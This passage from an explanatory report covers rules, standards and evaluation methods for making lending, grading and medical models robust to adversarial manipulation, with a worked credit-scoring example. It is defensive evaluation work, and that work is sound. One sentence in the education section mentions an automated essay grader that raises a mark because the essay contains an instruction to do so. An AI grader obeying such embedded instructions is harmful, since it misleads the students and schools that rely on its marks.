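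The robustness standard is further behind. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of prEN 18229, but part 2 is now about transparency. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on a separate part about robustness began on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the rules for credit and education take effect. The delay matters less for deliberate manipulation than the word "robustness" suggests, because the Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity issue.

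In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up AI standards by letting them skip the usual final vote if national members approve the draft. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a draft would have to wait for the next version. The first edition could therefore define adversarial examples too narrowly even if a researcher had pointed out the problem in a comment on the draft.

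Outsiders also have trouble following the work. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the German edition of the cybersecurity draft costs at least €149.80. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written.

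### American banks

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives the full text. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

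The guidance covers statistical models and most machine learning, including the tree ensembles and neural networks that lenders use to score applicants. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own. SR 26-2 would not apply to a language model that a lender used to read applicants' letters, even though language models are the easiest kind of model to manipulate with words.

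For the models it does cover, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe several kinds of check, none of which involves an attacker:

- *Testing during development*, for example on records or periods that the developers didn't use for training.
- *Conceptual soundness*, which means reviewing the model's design and assumptions. Where theory isn't much help, a bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
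- *Outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's predictions with what happened later.
- *Monitoring*, which looks for worse performance as customers, products or markets change.

A fragile model could pass all four. The five ordinary networks in TabularBench had similar accuracy on unaltered loans, so comparing those accuracies would not have shown which networks collapsed under attack. Interpretability measures can also mislead, as Slack and colleagues showed by fooling LIME and SHAP.

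Outcomes analysis could reveal successful lies, because more of the approved borrowers would default than the model predicted. But the lender would find out only after losing money, and a recession could produce the same figures.

SR 26-2 leaves room for adversarial testing. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed. Such an expert could reasonably ask what happens if applicants lie. The guidance also says banks should validate models they buy, though the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold the code, data or methodology. The bank may then only be able to query the model, which gives weaker evidence than full access would.

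The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew both the 2011 guidance and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

Bankers disagree about whether the new approach is an improvement. The American Bankers Association welcomed it as making room for responsible innovation. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that the regulators removed them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test such systems, in which case banks would have to guess which answers the examiners will accept.

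### American medicine and education

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers model the threats to a device and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. These tests would not necessarily reveal a weakness in the predictive model, since an attacker can fool the model without breaking into the device, for example by sticking an adversarial patch on a camera lens.

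In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that includes model evasion and data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider when they apply for approval. It doesn't set a maximum size for the changes to test or a minimum accuracy under attack, and even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation. The guidance covers devices, so it wouldn't apply to the software that insurers use to check claims.

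The Every Student Succeeds Act requires states' standardised school tests to be valid and reliable. An automated grader that raises an essay's mark because the essay contains an instruction to do so is neither valid nor reliable, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test graders with such essays. It also doesn't cover the homework and course assignments that teachers mark with automated graders.

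### Technical standards that nobody has to follow

Voluntary standards give the most detailed help with testing. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the two main international standards bodies, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of existing methods. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proof, according to the CEN-CENELEC entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

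BSI, the British standards body, describes statistical and empirical tests as a useful first step and formal methods as the way to establish stronger properties.

The series is about neural networks, but many lenders use tree ensembles, for which exact proofs are often easier. No law described here requires its use. The draft European cybersecurity standard has no normative references, so a developer can comply with it without applying any other standard, including this series.

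The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of AI 100-2, its guide to attacks and defences, in March 2025. The guide classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. It also discusses the limits of known defences. A bank writing a threat model could use the guide to check for attacks it had missed, though the guide is not itself a test.

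| Instrument | Who has to follow it | What it asks about manipulation | Test or threshold | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems sold or used in the EU | Resilience to attack, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | None named | 2 December 2027 for credit and education; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | Nobody, but following it will give a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it | Adversarial testing with stated attacker knowledge | A clause on acceptance criteria | Draft; sent out for comment in May 2026 |
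| prEN 18229-5 (robustness) | Nobody, with the same benefit | No draft yet | No draft yet | Work began in August 2026 |
| SR 26-2 | Nobody; written mainly for US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Nothing | None | Since 17 April 2026 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Nobody; written for device manufacturers | Consider model evasion and data poisoning | None | Draft of January 2025 |
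| ISO/IEC 24029 | Nobody | Methods for assessing neural networks | Methods, including proof | Parts 1 and 2 published; part 3 in draft in February 2026 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Nobody | A classification of attacks and defences | None | Current edition from March 2025 |

### Flexible principles or fixed tests

All of these instruments leave developers to decide how robust a model has to be. Many lawyers and regulators think this is right, because the appropriate protection depends on how the model is used. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, proposes criteria for adjusting controls, including robustness and cybersecurity, in proportion to the risk.

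The technical evidence partly supports this view. A limit of 8/255 makes sense for the colours in a photograph but not for an applicant's income or an essay. Even within lending and fraud, freezing the fields that an attacker can't control had very different effects on two of FraudBench's datasets. If a regulator wrote a single permitted set into law, it would be wrong for most models.

Fixed tests also go out of date. If a regulator had required credit models to withstand CPGD, an early attack designed to keep altered records valid, all five TabularBench designs would have passed on the Lending Club data. CPGD's successor, CAPGD, defeated one of those designs almost completely. Developers who know which attack the regulator will use can also train their models against that attack alone. Several defences that later failed had in effect been trained this way.

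Cost is another objection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave developers more time without fixing this. Compulsory attack testing and robustness proofs would add to the burden, especially for small developers.

The argument for fixed tests is that developers who choose their own tests can pick ones their models will pass. A developer could run only a one-step attack, like the one that failed against Ballet and colleagues' fragile credit networks, truthfully report the result, and describe the model's resilience as appropriate. A supervisor would need a lot of expertise to object. Buyers would have trouble too, since a school can't compare two grading models if each vendor has used a different attack.

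Standard tests have worked well in research. AutoAttack exposed many exaggerated robustness claims, and because Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum, researchers were still free to design better attacks. Developers might welcome a similar minimum from a regulator, because they can't tell from the word "appropriate" when they have done enough.

Most objections to fixed tests are to fixing the permitted set or relying on a single attack, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A regulator could let each bank define its own attackers and still require a minimum set of attacks for each type of model. It could keep the list of attacks outside the law and update it every year. The draft cybersecurity standard could add similar requirements, since it already has clauses on choosing attacks and stating what the attacker knows.

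A pass mark for robustness is harder to justify. If a regulator required 70% robust accuracy for credit models, the adversarially trained TabTransformer would pass with 70.3%, but only against one attack and under one limit on the attacker's changes. Nobody has shown that 70% is enough to keep a lender's losses acceptable. The right threshold depends on how many applicants lie and how much each successful lie costs, which a lender can estimate better than a lawmaker can. Requiring the lender to publish the result would at least let others question it.

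## What an adequate evaluation before deployment contains

No law or guidance specifies how much manipulation a lender's model must withstand, so the lender must set that level itself and show that the model meets it. Engineers in safety-critical industries present such arguments in an *assurance case* or *safety case*, which nuclear operators in Britain must produce. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes a standard that defines it as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended in a defined environment.

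The writer of an assurance case starts with one main claim and splits it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. A lender's main claim might be that dishonest applicants will cost it no more than $300,000 a year. Whether that is true depends on how many applicants lie, which lies they can tell, how often those lies fool the model and what a bad loan costs. Attacks and proofs provide evidence only on how often the lies fool the model. The rest of the evidence has to come from fraud investigators and the lender's accounts.

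The writer also has to justify each step from evidence to claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses the inference that because no new type of cyberattack has caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, an AI-enabled one won't either. A lender makes a similar inference from past to future when it uses last year's applications to predict how its model will handle next year's. If the lender states why it expects the two years' applications to be alike, a critic can dispute the reason.

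Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built a safety-case template that uses robustness tests, mainly for robots such as underwater vehicles. Its central figure is the chance that the model gets the next input wrong,

$$\lambda=\int \mathbf{1}[x\text{ is misclassified}]\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ describes how often each input occurs in normal use. They estimate how often the model errs near each known input and give more weight to the inputs that occur more often. They argue that proving there are no errors at all is neither necessary nor realistic.

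This works for an underwater vehicle, because sea conditions don't change to exploit the vehicle's weaknesses, but not for a credit model that a fraud ring is probing. For deliberate manipulation, the template needs robust accuracy in place of $\lambda$, calculated over randomly drawn applicants who each tell the most effective lie available to them.

### The steps and the failures they prevent

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
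|---|---|
| State the claim and the pass mark before testing | The developer chooses a pass mark that the model has already reached |
| Write the threat model with people who know the fraud | The model withstands invisible noise but not a forged payslip |
| Decide what access the tester needs | A search that lacked gradients or code finds nothing, and the model looks robust |
| Run several attacks, including some designed for this model, and fail a case if any of them succeeds | The report gives each attack's result separately and overstates robustness |
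| Add certificates where possible | Nobody knows whether the remaining cases are robust or the attacks were weak |
| Test the whole system, including the people who check its decisions | An attacker exploits a weakness outside the model |
| Report both bounds, the sampling error and the unresolved cases | Readers mistake an upper bound for a guarantee |
| List the events that require a new test | The lender relies on results for a model or threat that has since changed |

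The attack step should follow the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

Stating the pass mark in advance doesn't help much if the developer can keep testing until the model passes. Suppose the mark is 70% and a model's true rate is 68.5%. On one random sample of 2,000 cases, it has about a 7% chance of scoring 70% or more. With ten fresh samples, it has about a 54% chance of passing at least once. The lender should also limit the number of attempts and report all of them.

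To build its threat model, a lender could borrow HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry that Dong and colleagues use to find hazards. A group of experts goes through a design with prompts such as "too much", "too little" and "no", and asks what each would lead to. The lender's loan officers and fraud investigators could do this with the application form.

An adequate evaluation checks what happens when an applicant leaves the income field blank. If the software fills in the average income, anyone who earns less can raise their score by leaving out their income. Attacks that only change numbers would not reveal this weakness. A certificate for the model wouldn't cover it either, because it is in the code that prepares the record.

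### Choosing the pass mark

Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to decide whether a system is safe enough. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the FDA has a similar rule for new medical devices. A principle from British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", given the cost and effort of reducing it further. For self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, researchers often compare the system with human performance.

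A lender can easily compare a new model with its current scorecard by running the same attacks on both, but matching the scorecard proves little if the scorecard is also easy to fool. Comparing the model with a human loan officer can mislead too, because a lie that fools the model will keep working for everyone who hears about it until the lender changes the model, while different loan officers may not all fall for the same lie.

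The lender can instead work backwards from the losses it can afford. In an invented example, 200 people who would default are willing to lie on their applications each year. Each one the lender approves costs it $5,000, and it can afford to lose $300,000, so it can approve at most 60 of them. If they all find the best available lie, the model has to reject at least 140 of the 200, which requires robust accuracy of 70% on applicants of this kind.

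### The constructed example under two rules

The lender tests a small neural network on 2,000 past applications from people who later defaulted, so the right answer is always to reject. The network rejects 1,800 of the unaltered applications. A gradient attack gets 190 of those approved and a query attack gets 150. Both attacks succeed on 70 of the same applications, so together they flip 270. A verifier then proves that the network is robust on 1,100 of the remaining 1,530 and runs out of time on the rest.

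| Result | Cases | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 1,800 | 90% |
| Correct and not flipped by either attack | 1,530 | 76.5% |
| Correct and certified | 1,100 | 55% |
| Neither flipped nor certified | 430 | 21.5% |

Robust accuracy on this sample is therefore between 55% and 76.5%. If the lender had reported only the more successful attack, the upper bound would have been 80.5%.

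For future applicants, the upper figure has a sampling error, at 95% confidence, of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.765\times0.235}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.019,$$

or about 1.9 percentage points. The lower figure's is about 2.2 points. Both are much smaller than the 21.5-point gap between the bounds, so testing more applications would help less than resolving the 430 open cases.

If the lender requires at least 70% of cases to survive the attacks, which counts all 430 unresolved cases as safe, the model passes even after subtracting the sampling error. If the lender instead requires at least 70% to have a certificate, which counts the unresolved cases as unsafe, the same model fails by 15 points. Under these bounds, the lender would approve between 47 and 90 of the 200 liars and lose between $235,000 and $450,000, so it can't tell whether its losses would stay within its $300,000 limit.

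A new attack would have to flip more than 130 of the 430 open cases to bring the model below 70%. That seems unlikely if the first two attacks were strong, but quite possible if they were standard attacks that nobody adapted to this model. The certificate rule seems the better default for a network this small, because the lender can give the verifier more time or choose a model that is easier to verify. The rule would effectively ban any model that no verifier can handle.

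The lender also has to decide in advance how to treat sampling error. With a pass mark of 75%, the model would pass on the measured 76.5% but fail if the lender subtracted 1.9 points for sampling error.

### Why a single robustness score can mislead

Vendors may prefer to report a single score, but researchers haven't agreed on one for tabular data. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, note that no universal robustness metric exists and propose their own in a tool called AURORA. Its score is 100 minus the average of three percentages:

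- the share of targeted attacks that get the output the attacker wanted
- the share of predictions that change
- the relative loss of accuracy

AURORA reduces the first two when the altered records are invalid or very different from the originals. A score of 20 or less means the model is "not robust", and a score from 61 to 80 means it is "robust".

Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a CatBoost model (a tree ensemble) that detects network intrusions from four fields. With attacks that kept each field valid, the model scored 65 when they averaged over all the attacks, but 13 when they used the most successful attack for each measure. The same test results could therefore support calling the model either robust or not robust.

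The average is so high partly because one of the four attacks, ZOO, never changed a prediction. Leaving it out would lower the average score to about 54, so a developer could raise a model's score by adding attacks that don't work. The strongest attack, A2PM, cut accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%.

When Silva and colleagues ran the other three attacks without the validity rules, the model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions without the rules and 42.9% with them, but AURORA gave the invalid records almost no weight. FraudBench has the same problem when testers discard invalid records afterwards. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests with unsuitable attacks could wrongly conclude that a model is robust. In *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, the master's thesis that introduced the tool, Silva (2025) had already recommended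 the worst-case score for high-stakes uses.

Even the worst-case score of 13 uses whole attacks instead of combining them record by record. AURORA also doesn't yet enforce relations between fields, such as that between a loan's amount and its instalment. A lender would do better to report robust accuracy for a stated permitted set, with both bounds, because the meaning of that measure doesn't depend on how many weak attacks the tester included.

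### What practitioners think an audit needs

In October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues published 44 requirements for robustness audits in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They derived 43 of the requirements from 74 studies, which they selected from 2,890 records. They asked 128 practitioners to rate those 43, and 81.20% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". They added the last requirement in response to the practitioners' comments, so it was not rated.

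The list covers noise and drift as well as attacks. These requirements matter most for claims about deliberate manipulation:

- *Scope.* The audit defines the claim, the system's boundary, the types of disturbance and any exclusions.
- *Access.* A policy says what the auditor can inspect, and the audit explains how any restrictions limit the conclusion.
- *Independence.* The audit discloses who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system.
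- *Early expert involvement.* Experts help choose the tests and acceptance criteria before testing starts.
- *Probing.* Auditors use adversarial examples and add other methods where one isn't enough.
- *Defences around the model.* Auditors compare the system's behaviour with and without each filter or review step.
- *Outside components.* The audit identifies models, data and services from other organisations, and says which of them the auditor couldn't examine. This is the requirement added after the survey.
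- *Reassessment.* Auditors test again when the model, its data or the known attacks change.

The ratings show that people find these requirements sensible, but not that following them leads to better audits. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't tried the requirements in a real audit. Many of the requirements are also hard to disagree with, such as the one that auditors should check the quality of their data. A survey that made people choose between requirements on a fixed budget would reveal more about priorities.

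The sample is weak too. Only 8.31% of the people invited responded, 57% of the valid respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The literature search found only papers that mentioned interviews or surveys, so it probably missed much of the technical research on attacks. Deloitte, which sells auditing services, partly funded the work, though Owotogbe and colleagues say it had no role in the study.

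The list works best as a check for omissions. It is designed to leave the choice of tests and thresholds to each auditor, who could therefore address every item and still run a weak attack.

### Who should test, and what it costs

A model's developers know it best and have full access, but they want it to pass the evaluation. An outside auditor has less reason to want that, unless the developer pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time. One sensible arrangement is for the developers to run the standard attacks and for a separate team with full access to design the adaptive ones. A large bank could use the staff who already validate its models as that team. A small lender or a school would have to pay an outsider or rely on the vendor's evidence.

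Outsiders can also review the argument without repeating the tests. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, recommends that developers combine their evidence about safeguards against misuse and their plan for regular reassessment into one justification, and share it with third parties for criticism. It also suggests publishing a version, redacted if necessary. A lender could publish its pass mark and results but withhold the lies that fooled its model. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* provides an example safety case.

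Testing tabular models takes little computing time. In Silva and colleagues' tests, A2PM took 0.17 seconds to attack 1,000 records, while the slowest attack took 422 seconds and was much less effective. In the lending example, running a verifier for up to 100 seconds on each of the 1,530 surviving cases would take at most 42.5 hours on one machine.

The main expense is probably the specialist who designs the adaptive attacks. AI agents have carried out clinical audits for less than a dollar each, but they followed a plan someone else had written. Some practitioners in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey warned against overburdening low-risk systems. A lender that makes small loans could reasonably do less testing, as long as it also claims less about its model's robustness.

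### When other controls can stand in for proof

If too few cases have certificates, the lender in the constructed example could keep the model and confirm each applicant's income with the tax authority, which would remove income from the permitted set. Or it could replace the model with a linear scorecard, which is less accurate but fully verifiable. The table gives invented results for both options.

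| Option | Correct when unaltered | Survive attacks | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90% | 76.5% | 55% |
| Same network, income confirmed | 90% | 84% | 73% |
| Linear scorecard | 85% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Both alternatives would pass the 70% certificate rule, even after subtracting the sampling error. Confirming income keeps the more accurate model but adds a cost for every application, and it works only if applicants can't influence the confirmation. If the lender asked for payslips instead, it would have to measure how many forgeries its staff catch. The scorecard wrongly approves 100 more of the 2,000 defaulters even when nobody lies. Whether those extra errors are worth accepting depends on how many applicants do lie.

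Rate limits help only against attackers who need many decisions from the deployed model, and a gang can get around them by spreading its attempts over many accounts. A lender that relies on a rate limit should tie it to something hard to duplicate, such as a verified identity, and repeat its test attacks under the same query limit.

Human review can help if the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as what an employer said in a phone call. But its benefit is easy to overestimate, because a consistent, plausible lie may fool both the model and the reviewer. Suppose 20% of altered applications get past the model, and reviewers miss 20% of ordinary bad applications. Multiplying the two rates gives 4% getting past both, but this is correct only if reviewers are just as good at catching the applications that fooled the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns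 against pooling evidence without considering this kind of dependence.

The lender can measure the combined rate directly by mixing successful attacks into the reviewers' normal work without telling them which files are attacks. The test should use a realistic workload. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues warned of "rubber-stamping", and a reviewer with two minutes per file may approve most files without properly checking them.

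### When to test again

Certificates and attack results apply to one version of the system. If the lender lowers its approval cutoff, an application that was safely below the old cutoff may be within reach of the new one, so the verifier has to check it again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends stating which changes or observations require restrictions or a new evaluation. For a credit model, the list could include:

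- *Changes to the system*, such as retraining, a new cutoff, a new field or a different data supplier.
- *Changes in incentives*, such as larger loans, which make more expensive lies worthwhile.
- *Changes in what attackers know*, such as a leak of the parameters or a new published attack.
- *Warning signs*, such as more early defaults than predicted, or many applications with the same unusual combination of answers.

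The lender doesn't have to repeat everything each time. A leak of the parameters, for instance, doesn't affect the certificates, but it undermines any result that assumed the attacker could only query the model. After a minor software update, it may be enough to rerun the saved attacks and check that the outputs haven't changed. The lender should also schedule a full test at fixed intervals, because attackers may improve without the lender noticing.

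Data from the model's use can also test the assumptions behind the pass mark. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes a structure for combining such data with test results. In the constructed example, the lender assumed that 200 people a year would lie. If investigators find 300, the lender can still tolerate approving only 60 of them, so the required robust accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. The original network would then fail even the attack rule.
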